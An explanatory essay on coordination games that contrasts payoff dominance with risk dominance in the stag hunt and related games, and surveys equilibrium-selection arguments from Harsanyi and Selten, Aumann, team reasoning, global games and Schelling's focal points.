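# Pareto-dominant and risk-dominant equilibria in coordination games, and which one a population reaches

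## Two ways to rank the equilibria of a coordination game

In a coordination game, each person does best by doing what the others do. Examples include drivers choosing a side of the road and colleagues settling on a file format. Such a game has more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium, because whatever everyone else already does is worth doing too, and some equilibria may be better than others. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant, or Pareto-dominant (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. It is risk-dominant, roughly speaking, if its action is the better bet for someone who has no idea what the others will do. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out both criteria in a 1988 theory of how rational players choose among equilibria. Sometimes the same equilibrium meets both criteria, but when different equilibria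 meet them, it is far from obvious which one a population will reach.

### The game and its equilibria

*The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms 2004) takes the standard example from a passage in Rousseau. A hunting party can catch a deer only if every hunter stays at his post, but a hunter who sees a hare run past will be tempted to chase it. In the two-player version, the hunters choose between stag and hare at the same moment, without talking. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and a payoff matrix lists the payoffs for every combination of choices. Both players here face the same payoffs, so the matrix only needs to show one player's.

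| | The other plays stag | The other plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| Play stag | a | b |
| Play hare | c | d |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. The hunt is a coordination game if a is greater than c, which makes stag the best reply to stag, and d is greater than b, which makes hare the best reply to hare. Joint stag and joint hare are then both Nash equilibria. If a is also greater than d, joint stag is the payoff-dominant one.

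Nash equilibrium alone does not determine whether the players choose stag or hare. A player who expects the other to play hare has no reason to play stag, however high the payoff when both play stag. Predicting their choice also requires an account of what each player expects the other to do.

### Deviation losses and the critical share

Suppose a player thinks the other will choose stag with probability p. Playing stag then has an expected payoff of pa + (1 − p)b, and playing hare has one of pc + (1 − p)d. Subtract the second from the first, and stag turns out to be a best reply whenever

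p(a − c) ≥ (1 − p)(d − b).

The two differences in brackets are the deviation losses. A player who abandons joint stag while the other stays loses a − c. A player who abandons joint hare while the other stays loses d − b. Solving for p gives the smallest probability at which stag becomes a best reply, which is the critical share of stag:

p* = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

Hare's critical share is whatever remains, 1 − p*.

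Stag is risk-dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, which means that p* is below one half. By the other common definition, which compares the deviation losses directly, stag is risk-dominant if a − c is greater than d − b. The two definitions are equivalent because the fraction above is below one half exactly when its numerator, d − b, is smaller than the other term in its denominator, a − c. A quick check by hand is whether a + b exceeds c + d, since those are the row totals in the table. Harsanyi and Selten's definition multiplies the two players' deviation losses at each equilibrium and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. With identical players each product is a square, so the result is the same, but the product also works for players with different payoffs.

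At exactly p* the player is indifferent, which produces a third equilibrium in which each player picks stag with probability p*. This equilibrium is fragile because a player who comes to think stag slightly more likely than p* strictly prefers stag, and one who comes to think it slightly less likely strictly prefers hare. The critical share therefore divides beliefs into two basins of attraction, with beliefs above it leading to joint stag and beliefs below it leading to joint hare. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, define the "size of the basin of attraction of stag" as the highest probability of hare at which a player would still choose stag, or 1 − p*.

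### Two worked examples

Two examples show the difference between the criteria. In a pure coordination game, two players get 2 each if they match on the better option, 1 each if they match on the worse, and nothing if they fail to match. In the stag hunt, with Skyrms's payoffs, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, a player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

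| | Pure coordination game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the better option, or stag (a) | 2 | 4 |
| The better option, or stag, chosen alone (b) | 0 | 0 |
| The worse option, or hare, chosen alone (c) | 0 | 3 |
| Both choose the worse option, or hare (d) | 1 | 3 |
| Loss from leaving the better equilibrium (a − c) | 2 | 1 |
| Loss from leaving the worse equilibrium (d − b) | 1 | 3 |
| Critical share of the better option, or stag | 1/3 | 3/4 |
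| Risk-dominant action | the better option | hare |

A player should hunt stag only if at least 75 percent sure that the other will too. At even odds, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2, while hunting hare guarantees 3, so an unsure player should hunt hare, even though both players would be better off hunting stag. Skyrms calls what they lack "a measure of trust". In the pure coordination game, a player at even odds expects 1 from the better option and one half from the worse, so doubt about the other player is no reason to choose the worse one.

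The "risk" in these calculations comes from strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what other people will do even when everyone knows the payoffs. This is different from a dislike of gambling, but the two interact if the payoffs are sums of money. Dal Bó and colleagues note that risk-averse players have a smaller basin for stag. If players value money by its square root, for instance, the critical share in the stag hunt rises from 75 to about 87 percent. In the pure coordination game, the same change raises the critical share of the better option from 33 to about 41 percent. That share would stay under one half for any player who prefers more money to less, because matching on the better option is still worth more than matching on the worse.

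### When the two criteria agree

The pure coordination example is one case of a general rule. If failing to match pays the same whichever action a player chose, so that b = c, then a − c > d − b exactly when a > d, and the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one. Hansen and Kaarbøe (1998) note in passing in *Equilibrium Selection and the Rate of Convergence in Coordination Games* that the two criteria differ in general but coincide in symmetric pure coordination games.

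This matters for explaining why people stick with an inferior convention. In a stag hunt, they may well do so because it is safer. But suppose there are two messaging services that cannot exchange messages, and one is better than the other. Someone who picks the service that the other person doesn't use is equally cut off whichever service it is. The worse service is therefore no safer, and the riskiness of the better one cannot explain why people stay on the worse one. Only expectations, or the history behind them, can keep them there: a user who is more than two-thirds sure that the other person will be on the worse service does better to choose it too.

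For the criteria to conflict, then, the payoffs from miscoordination have to differ, and by enough. Rearranging the inequalities shows how much is enough. Joint stag is payoff-dominant and hare is risk-dominant when

c − b > a − d > 0.

The left term is the advantage of having played hare if the players fail to match, and the middle term is the advantage of joint stag over joint hare. In the stag hunt these are 3 and 1. Raising the payoff for a lone stag hunter from 0 to 2.5 changes them to 0.5 and 1. A lone stag hunter still earns less than a hare hunter, but stag's critical share falls to one third and the two rankings no longer conflict. With the other payoffs at their original values, stag also becomes risk-dominant once joint stag pays more than 6.

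Risk dominance depends only on a − c and d − b, the payoff differences a player faces when deciding alone. Payoff dominance compares a with d, and no player can move from one to the other alone. A change in payoffs can therefore reverse one ranking without affecting the other. Suppose we subtract 2 from a player's payoff in the stag hunt whenever the *other* player hunts stag. Joint stag now gives 2 and hare against stag gives 1, while stag against hare still gives 0 and joint hare 3. Best replies do not change and stag's critical share is still 3/4, but joint hare is now the better equilibrium for both players. Anyone who thinks that rational players look only at their own incentives will find it odd that payoff dominance should guide them.

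A coordination game may also have no payoff-dominant equilibrium. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young 1996) gives an example in which a man and a woman each propose who will own the property in their marriage, and both get zero if the proposals differ. Sole ownership by either gives the owner 5 and the other 1, while joint ownership gives each of them 3. Each partner does best as sole owner, so no equilibrium is best for both. Joint ownership is still risk-dominant, because the product of the deviation losses is 9 for joint ownership and 5 for each form of sole ownership.

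People may not play an equilibrium even when it meets both criteria. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment on a two-action game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Only half of the subjects chose the action for that equilibrium.

### What different authors mean by the names

Writers label these games differently, so results about different games can seem to contradict each other. Young, like Hansen and Kaarbøe, uses "pure coordination" for games in which any failure to match pays zero, and he includes games where the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* uses the term only for games whose equilibria all pay every player the same, like the choice between driving on the left and on the right, which excludes the 2, 1 and 0 game above. Sugden, discussing a 1975 paper by the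 philosopher David Gauthier, also separates the two kinds and calls games like the 2, 1 and 0 game Hi-Lo, a name he credits to Michael Bacharach. Other writers call any coordination game "pure" if the players have no conflict of interest, which would include the stag hunt. Here a pure coordination game is one in which failing to match pays a player the same whichever action they chose.

The definition of "stag hunt" also varies. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, require the safe action to give a fixed payoff regardless of what others do. Skyrms also admits games in which hare yields slightly more if the other player hunts stag, since there is then no competition for the hare. Dal Bó and colleagues include every symmetric two-action game with two equilibria of which one is better for both players, so they count the 2, 1 and 0 game as a stag hunt.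 A finding about "stag hunts" may therefore cover games where stag is the risk-dominant choice.

People also confuse the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma, the better-known model of failed cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, c is greater than a, so a player does best by defecting even if the other is certain to cooperate, and joint cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect.

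Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In Skyrms's example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.6. The players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Over the whole run, two trigger players get 5 each on average and two defectors 2.5 each, while a trigger player who meets a defector gets 1.5 and the defector 4.5. Cooperation between trigger players is therefore an equilibrium, as is permanent defection. By the formula above, the critical share of the trigger strategy is two thirds, so permanent defection is risk-dominant.

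### From two players to a population

Most of the interesting cases involve many people, and the usual way to model them is to imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play the two-person game. The probability that a player meets a stag hunter then equals the share of the others who hunt stag. The algebra stays the same, but p now stands for a share of people instead of a belief.

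In a population of 101 people, each person may meet any of the other 100. In the stag hunt, stag is the better choice only if more than 75 of those 100 play it. If everyone starts out hunting hare, 76 people would have to switch to stag before anyone else had a reason to follow, whereas only 26 stag hunters need to switch to hare to make hare better for the rest. In the pure coordination game, 34 adopters among the other 100 are enough to make the better option worth choosing.

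Skyrms shows what happens when actions that earn more than the average become more common and actions that earn less become rarer. A population with more than 75 percent stag hunters ends up all stag, and one with fewer ends up all hare, so hare's basin of attraction is three times the size of stag's. A population that starts near all-hare cannot leave by this process alone, because hare always earns more there.

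Translating beliefs into population shares assumes that people meet at random in pairs. If people deal mostly with a few neighbours, each person's best choice depends on the share of those neighbours who hunt stag, which may be very different from the share in the whole population. The threshold also rises when a hunt needs more people. Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt in which everyone has to take part. If the payoffs stay at 4, 0 and 3, and each of the others hunts stag independently with the same probability, that probability must be at least 75 percent with two hunters, as before, for stag to be as good a choice as hare. It must be about 97 percent with ten hunters and about 99.97 percent with a thousand. If a thousand people meet in pairs, the threshold is still 75 percent.

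## Which equilibrium rational players should choose

In the stag hunt, payoff dominance favours joint stag and risk dominance favours joint hare, so a theory of rational play has to put one criterion above the other. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in 1988, but Harsanyi dropped that priority in 1995. Most of the dispute is about what reason a player could have to expect the other to hunt stag, when the other is equally rational and is looking for the same kind of reason.

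### Harsanyi and Selten's order of priority

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that picks exactly one equilibrium in every game. In the survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) derives their theory from three requirements. The recommendation must be unique, it must be self-enforcing, so that no player gains by departing from it alone, and it must depend only on the mathematical structure of the game. The names of the actions, what the players did in the past and which equilibrium their neighbours play therefore cannot affect the recommendation.

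Their procedure starts with a set of candidate equilibria and repeatedly discards those that other candidates dominate. Payoff dominance outranks risk dominance in this procedure, so the theory selects joint stag. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) give the reasoning: risk dominance matters only to players who are unsure what the others will do, and if one equilibrium is best for everyone, it is obvious what to do. People also defend joint stag by arguing that two hunters who could talk would agree on it, and since both know this, they can hunt stag without talking.

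Carlsson and van Damme object that such arguments "almost amount to simply postulating collective rationality". They describe a bet that pays $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both to accept. But accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 percent sure that the other person will accept, and Carlsson and van Damme believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk first.

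When there are more than two players, a preference for the better equilibrium can also lead to one that is worse for everyone. In an example from van Damme, player 3 can stop the game at once, which gives everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 play a coordination game. If those two match on one action, all three players get 2. If they match on the other, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If they fail to match, everyone gets nothing. The equilibrium that gives everyone 2 is better for all three than the one in which player 3 stops the game. But once player 3 has let the game continue, players 1 and 2 do better by matching on the action that gives them 3 each. If player 3 expects them to do that, player 3 should stop the game, and everyone ends up with 1.

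### What the axioms for risk dominance require

Harsanyi and Selten did not simply stipulate that the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses is the less risky one. For games with two players and two actions, they showed that it is the only ranking that satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: in every game, either one of the two equilibria risk-dominates the other, or they tie.
- Symmetry: if the players' positions mirror each other and they disagree about which equilibrium is better, the equilibria tie.
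- Best-reply invariance: if two games have the same best replies to every belief, the ranking is the same in both.
- Payoff monotonicity: if an equilibrium is ahead or tied, and one player's payoff in that equilibrium rises while all other payoffs stay the same, it is then ahead.

A player's best replies depend only on the player's critical share, so by best-reply invariance the ranking can depend only on the two critical shares. In Young's example, a couple each propose who will own the property. If joint ownership is not an option, the man should propose sole ownership by himself if he is at least one-sixth sure that the woman will propose it too, while she needs to be at least five-sixths sure that he will. These critical shares add up to 1, as they do in every game where the two players' positions are mirror images. By symmetry the equilibria in such games tie, and by invariance they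 also tie in any other game whose critical shares add up to 1. Starting from such a tie, raising a player's payoff in one equilibrium lowers that player's critical share for it and brings the sum below 1, and by monotonicity that equilibrium then risk-dominates the other. So joint stag risk-dominates joint hare exactly when the two players' critical shares for stag add up to less than 1. In the stag hunt they add up to 1.5, so joint hare risk-dominates joint stag.

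For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten replaced the axioms with an account of how expectations form. Each player starts out thinking that the others already know which of two equilibria is the solution, and assigns some probability to its being joint stag. Players don't know each other's probabilities, so they treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the two-player stag hunt, a player hunts stag only if this probability is above 3/4, so each expects the other to hunt stag with probability 1/4. The best reply is hare, and the process stops there. In general, it continues until plans and expectations agree. Carlsson and van Damme call the rule "somewhat ad hoc" because nothing in the game makes all those probabilities equally likely.

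### The invariance problem

Payoff dominance violates best-reply invariance, as the earlier example of subtracting 2 from the payoffs against stag showed. Subtracting 3 instead turns the stag hunt into a pure coordination game in which hare is the better option.

| | Stag hunt | After subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag (a) | 4 | 1 |
| Stag against hare (b) | 0 | 0 |
| Hare against stag (c) | 3 | 0 |
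| Both hunt hare (d) | 3 | 3 |
| Loss from leaving joint stag (a − c) | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from leaving joint hare (d − b) | 3 | 3 |
| Critical share of stag | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | joint hare | joint hare |
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | joint stag | joint hare |

The same reduction works for any symmetric two-action coordination game. Subtracting c from the payoffs against stag and b from the payoffs against hare leaves a game with payoffs of a − c for joint stag, d − b for joint hare and zero when the players fail to match. Risk dominance in the original game is the same as payoff dominance in the reduced one.

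Suppose the 3 is a fine that a player pays whenever the other player hunts stag. The player can't affect whether the fine is due, so a theory that recommends stag without the fine and hare with it must be using something other than the player's own incentives. Anyone who judges choices by those incentives alone will count this against the theory.

Defenders of payoff dominance can accept this description and reject the conclusion. Neither player can avoid the fine alone, but together they can avoid it by both hunting hare. If the right question is what the pair should do, subtracting the fine changes the answer because it changes which outcome is best for them. The example therefore doesn't refute payoff dominance, but it shows that a defence of it has to rely on more than the players' best replies.

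### Can the players promise to hunt stag?

If the hunters could talk beforehand, they might agree to hunt stag, and each would then have a reason to expect the other to do so. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that such an agreement can be worthless even though hunting stag together is an equilibrium. In his version of the stag hunt, the payoffs are 9 for joint stag, 0 for stag alone, 8 for hare against stag, and 7 for joint hare. The critical share of stag is 7/8.

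Suppose one hunter promises to hunt stag. If she means it, she wants the other to hunt stag, because she then gets 9 instead of 0. If she plans to hunt hare, she still wants the other to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore make the same promise either way, so a listener who understands this learns nothing from it about what she will do.

The argument needs c to be greater than d, so that even a hare hunter gains when the other hunts stag. Gold and Colman suggest this might be so because two people hunting hares may end up chasing the same one. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, c and d are both 3. A player who plans to hunt hare doesn't care what the other does and so has nothing to gain from a false promise. In the pure coordination game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, c is less than d. A player who plans to choose the worse option wants the other to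 choose it too and would lose by promising the better one, so that promise is good evidence of what the player will do. Two games with the same critical share may therefore differ in whether talk can help, which is another difference that best replies do not capture.

In their 1996 reply, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would bring about the better outcome anyway, according to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, which reports an experimental test of his conjecture. Their suspicion is plausible because a hunter who expects the other to believe her promise to hunt stag does best by keeping it, since she gets 9 for stag and 8 for hare. She has a reason to promise stag and hunt hare only if she thinks the chance that the other will believe her and hunt stag is below 7/8. Whether she has a reason to keep her promise therefore depends on whether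 she expects it to work, which makes talking itself a kind of coordination game with a good and a bad equilibrium. Rationality alone does not determine which of the two the players will be in. Farrell had also suggested that it matters whether the speaker chooses what to say before or after choosing what to do, because a speaker who has not yet chosen what to do can still be influenced by the thought that the other will believe her.

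### Why Harsanyi changed his mind

Harsanyi and Selten already knew of Aumann's argument in 1988 and discussed it in the postscript to their book. They conceded that free communication might not be enough, and that players could not be expected to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance "is part of the rationality concept they are using". Anyone who thought payoff dominance essential to rationality would therefore have to assume it from the start, as Harsanyi and Selten did. Gold and Colman report that the two regarded this as an unsatisfactory and temporary solution.

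Harsanyi (1995) dropped the preference for Pareto-dominant equilibria in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. According to Gold and Colman, Aumann's argument had convinced him. If even an explicit agreement to hunt stag may give neither player a reason to trust the other, a shared wish for such an agreement can hardly do so. The new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from these measures the probability of every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. As van Damme notes, it also compares the riskiness of all the equilibria at once, whereas the 1988 theory compared them in pairs. In games with more than two actions, pairwise comparison could produce a cycle in which equilibrium A risk-dominates B, B risk-dominates C, and C risk-dominates A.

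### Reasoning as a team

If the payoff-dominance principle only restates the intuition that people should go for the better equilibrium, its defenders must explain why a rational player would do so. The best test case is Hi-Lo, the pure coordination game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, because risk dominance does not complicate it. Gold and Colman note that virtually everyone in experiments chooses the better option. Yet standard game theory gives no reason to do so, because each player should choose the better option if the other will, and the same is true of the worse option.

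Gold and Colman call it a fallacy to escape the circular reasoning about what the other player will do by treating both options as equally likely, an assumption that favours the better option. If the argument were sound, the other player could also use it and would certainly choose the better option, so the odds would not be even. The same objection applies to a common defence of risk dominance. At even odds both stag hunters choose hare, so each should have expected the other to choose hare with certainty. Hare is still the right choice against an opponent who hunts hare, but the assumption of even odds can't justify it.

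Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different solution, called team reasoning. An individual reasoner asks what to do given what the other player will probably do, whereas a team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does their part in it. In the stag hunt, the best combination is for both players to hunt stag, so two players who know that they are both team reasoners will hunt stag. Sugden and Bacharach regard this as ordinary rational choice with the pair as the agent, and individual reasoning as the special case of a team with one member.

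Team reasoning is different from caring about the other player's payoff. Gold and Colman point out that such concern changes nothing in Hi-Lo, because both players always get the same payoff and any weighted average of the two is that same number. In the stag hunt, if each player cares equally about both payoffs, joint stag is still worth 4 and joint hare 3, while one stag and one hare are worth 1.5 to each player. The critical share of stag falls from 3/4 to 3/8, which makes stag risk-dominant. But joint hare remains an equilibrium, so even perfectly unselfish players would still have to work out which equilibrium the other expected.

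Team reasoning does more than the payoff-dominance principle in one respect, because it gives players a procedure for arriving at the better equilibrium, and that procedure has consequences in other games. For example, it can recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation isn't an equilibrium. But it works only if both players reason as a team and know that they do. This is close to assuming what team reasoning is supposed to prove, that each player can count on the other.

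Bacharach faced this difficulty by allowing for doubt. In his theory a player thinks in terms of "we" with some probability, ω, and a team reasoner takes that probability into account. Suppose that each stag hunter independently has probability ω of thinking this way, that anyone who doesn't hunts hare, and that the team wants the largest total payoff. A rule that team reasoners hunt stag gives the pair an expected total of

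8ω² + 6ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)²,

while joint hare gives 6. The rule does better only if ω is greater than 3/4, which is exactly the critical share that an individual reasoner needs. At least in this example, then, changing who does the reasoning leaves the strategic uncertainty where it was. The question of whether the other will hunt stag has become the question of whether the other thinks as part of a team.

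Under Sugden's assurance condition, a player should reason as a team member only if they have reason to believe that the others will too. His later work also allows a team to settle on any convention that gives each member more than they could guarantee themselves alone, even if a better one exists. Gold and Colman note that the worse equilibrium of Hi-Lo can then be a team solution, so team reasoning no longer singles out the payoff-dominant one.

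The remaining question is whether a rational person has to think as a team member. Bacharach treated this as a matter of psychology and expected that games with a single best outcome for everyone would tend to prompt team reasoning. Sugden thinks that people may choose to reason this way but that rationality doesn't require it. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice ought to cover which unit, such as the individual or the group, should do the choosing. Gold and Colman, who advocate team reasoning, see "probably insuperable" problems with that project and think that morality is a more promising basis. They therefore argue that hunting stag is rational if players identify with the group. This seems right, but it doesn't help a player who doesn't know whether the other player identifies with the group.

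### The Stackelberg heuristic

Colman and Bacharach (1997) offered another account of why people pick the better equilibrium. Under their Stackelberg heuristic, players assume that the other will anticipate their thinking. A player in the stag hunt expects the other to match whatever she chooses, so she hunts stag, which would give her 4, rather than hare, which would give her 3. The name comes from economic models in which one firm moves first and the other sees that move and responds.

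A game is "Stackelberg-soluble" if the strategies that both players reach in this way form a Nash equilibrium. Colman and Bacharach prove that every game of common interests, in which one outcome is better for all players than any other, is soluble and that its solution is always payoff-dominant. Players who use the heuristic in these games therefore reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium by each pursuing their own payoff, without reasoning as a group.

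The argument's weak point is its assumption that the other player will anticipate the choice. The hunters choose at the same moment and can't see each other, so one hunter's switch from hare to stag does not cause the other to switch. Colman and Bacharach suggest an evidentialist defence, in which a player may treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar person will choose. Gold and Colman say that most decision theorists reject this reasoning because it confuses correlation with causation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would lead players to cooperate even though defecting gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does.

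Gold and Colman describe a more modest version in which players only act as though the other could anticipate them, and their expectations turn out to be correct in equilibrium, but so do those of two hare hunters. The heuristic also ignores the payoff from hunting stag alone. If that payoff fell from 0 to minus 1,000, players using the heuristic would still hunt stag, although a player would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that the other would do the same for stag to be the better choice. The heuristic may well describe how some people think, but it doesn't justify choosing stag, because it assumes that the other player will respond with stag, which is what the player wanted to know.

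### Global games and small doubts about the payoffs

The arguments so far require that the players know the payoffs exactly, know that they both know them, and so on. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) dropped that requirement in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player sees them with a small private error. For games with two players and two actions, they proved, without assuming even odds at the outset, that rational players must play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

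Suppose hare yields θ whatever the other player does, joint stag yields 4 and stag alone yields 0. If the players knew θ exactly, both equilibria would exist for every θ between 0 and 4. The critical share of stag would be θ/4, so risk dominance would switch from stag to hare as θ rose past 2. Now suppose each player sees only an estimate of θ, with a small random error that is independent of the other player's. Before seeing their estimates, the players consider all values of θ from −1 to 5 equally likely.

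Suppose both players hunt stag when their estimate of hare's payoff is below some cutoff and hare when it is above. A player whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whose error is larger, so the other player's estimate is equally likely to be above the cutoff, leading them to hunt hare, or below it, leading them to hunt stag. Stag therefore has an expected payoff of half of 4, or 2, and hare has an expected payoff equal to the cutoff. The player must be indifferent at the cutoff, so the cutoff has to be 2, which is also where the risk-dominant equilibrium switches from stag to hare.

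This shows that no other cutoff can work, but it doesn't exclude rules that don't use a cutoff. To exclude those, the proof eliminates dominated choices step by step, starting from both extremes. An action is dominated if an alternative does better whatever the other player does. Hare is better for anyone whose estimate is above 4, since stag is never worth more than 4. If a player's estimate is exactly 4, the other player has a 50 percent chance of an estimate above 4, and so at least a 50 percent chance of hunting hare. Stag is then worth at most 2, so the player should hunt hare. The same is true for estimates slightly below 4. Once both players know this, the boundary above which everyone hunts hare moves down a little. The argument can be repeated as long as the boundary is above 2, because a player on the boundary expects at most 2 from stag and more than 2 from hare.

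At the other end, stag is better for anyone whose estimate is below 0. A player on that boundary thinks it at least 50 percent likely that the other will hunt stag, so stag is worth at least 2 to that player. The boundary below which everyone hunts stag therefore moves up, and it also stops at 2. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, hare's payoff of 3 is above 2, so rational players with very small doubts about the payoffs hunt hare.

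The size of the errors affects the number of rounds but not the cutoff at 2. If the errors are uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the first round moves the upper boundary from 4 to about 3.85 and the second to about 3.73. Reaching 3 takes eleven rounds, or more than a hundred if the errors are a tenth as large. A player whose estimate is 3 hunts hare because the other player may have a slightly higher estimate and may fear that the first player's is higher still, and so on up to someone who thinks the payoff from hare is over 4. Carlsson and van Damme admit that Rousseau attributed much less rationality to his hunters than this reasoning requires.

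This approach also answers the objection that even odds contradict themselves. In a global game, only a player exactly at the cutoff faces even odds, and those odds are about whose estimate is higher. Players well above or below the cutoff are almost certain what the other will do, and they are right. The cutoff also agrees with risk dominance when the payoff from hare depends on what the other player hunts. Van Damme works through a version in which the payoff from hare is 1 higher if the other hunts stag, as in Aumann's game. The cutoff falls to 1.5, which is again where the deviation losses are equal.

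### How much the result depends on the kind of doubt

The elimination can start only if an action is dominated at some estimate of θ. If both players knew that θ lay between 0 and 4, neither action would be dominated at any estimate, and both equilibria would survive. The players must therefore think it possible, however unlikely in this case, that hare is worth more than joint stag, and also possible that it is worth less than nothing.

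The doubts also have to be about something the players share. In the derivation above, θ is the same for both hunters, as it would be if it measured the number of hares in the forest. Carlsson and van Damme compare this with a different reading of Rousseau, in which each hunter may or may not happen to see a hare, independently of the other. Suppose hunting hare normally pays 3, but each hunter has a 10 percent chance of meeting a hare so tempting that he will certainly chase it. A hunter who has met no such hare expects 3.6 from hunting stag, provided the other also hunts stag unless tempted. Stag hunting therefore survives as an equilibrium, as it would at any chance up to 25 percent. Hunting hare all the time is also an equilibrium, so independent doubts of this kind don't select between the two. Carlsson and van Damme say that which kind of doubt is appropriate depends on the situation.

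With more than two players, global games and Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance can select different equilibria. Suppose the stag hunt succeeds only if all n hunters take part. A hunter at the cutoff thinks their own estimate is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The chance that all the others have lower estimates and hunt stag is therefore 1/n, and the cutoff is 4/n. Ten hunters should therefore hunt stag only if hare pays less than 0.4, whereas by Harsanyi and Selten's definition joint stag is risk-dominant until hare pays about 0.7. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner later extended the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions, as long as higher actions by others make a player's own higher actions more attractive. But they found that the equilibrium that survives may depend on fine details of the errors.

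The most damaging objection concerns public information. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) note that whether there is a unique equilibrium depends on how precise the players' private information is relative to their public information. Suppose both hunters hear a forecast that hare will pay 2, and the errors in the forecast and in their private estimates all follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each player then averages the forecast and the private estimate. Hunting stag at any estimate below about 6 is now an equilibrium. A player whose estimate is 6 expects hare to pay 4, but also thinks the other player's estimate is probably around 4, so the other will almost certainly hunt stag. Hunting hare at any estimate above about −2 is an equilibrium for the same reason, and so is the cutoff at 2. If the standard deviation of the private errors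 falls to 0.1 and the forecast is unchanged, only the cutoff at 2 remains an equilibrium.

Economists have used global games to analyse currency crises and bank runs, where people share a good deal of information. Morris and Shin give the example of prices, which all traders can see and use to coordinate, and this brings back multiple equilibria. Prices also reflect what traders know privately, so better private information can improve public information too. One therefore can't assume that private information will be precise enough, relative to public information, to leave a single equilibrium.

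## How focal points and the status quo shape expectations

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory leaves out the names of the actions and the players' past behavior, but people use both to coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. Any place and time would work if both chose it, but the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In another question, two people had to divide $100 by writing down separate claims, and would get nothing if the claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six of the 40 people asked claimed $50.

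Schelling called an answer a focal point if it stands out enough for each player to form the same expectation of "what the other expects him to be expected to do". It need not be better than the alternatives. For example, when two people try to meet in New York without having agreed on a place, one goes to Grand Central because she expects the other to go there, and she expects that because she thinks the other expects it of her.

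The reasoning is circular and would support any other place in the city, so being conspicuous does not by itself give a rational player a reason to choose an option. It does give the players a starting belief, however. If two options pay the same, each has a critical share of one half, so a player should choose the conspicuous one if she thinks the other player is even slightly more likely than not to choose it. When the payoffs differ, a weak cue may not be enough.

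### Convention and precedent

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's idea to explain how people keep coordinating without an agreement. Lewis noted that a salient equilibrium only has to be unique in some way that people notice, and "could be uniquely bad". An equilibrium can stand out because people reached it last time. Lewis's example came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents came to expect the original caller to call back.

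On Lewis's account, a convention is a regularity that people follow, expect others to follow, and want to follow provided the others do. They must also know all this about one another. Each time people follow the convention, they get more evidence that others will follow it next time, so it can outlast whatever started it, as did the convention in Oberlin that the original caller calls back when a call is cut off.

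### When payoffs, safety, labels and history disagree

An equilibrium can stand out because it has higher payoffs, is safer, has a noticeable label, or has been played before. Anyone who knows the payoffs can work out which equilibrium has higher payoffs and which is safer. A label helps people coordinate only if they notice the same thing about it, and past play helps only if they know the same history. Labels and history do not depend on the payoffs, so they can favour any equilibrium, including the worst.

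In the pure coordination game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, only a label or past play could draw players to the worse option. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, the action with the higher possible payoff is also riskier, so a label or past play could favour either action.

The critical share measures how strong a cue has to be. Suppose everyone who doesn't follow the cue chooses the other action. In the pure coordination game, a label on the worse option is worth following only if more than two-thirds of the others will follow it. A precedent for hunting stag is worth following only if more than three-quarters of the others will follow it, while for hare the threshold is only a quarter. If 70 percent of people would follow a precedent for stag, a player who knows this should still hunt hare.

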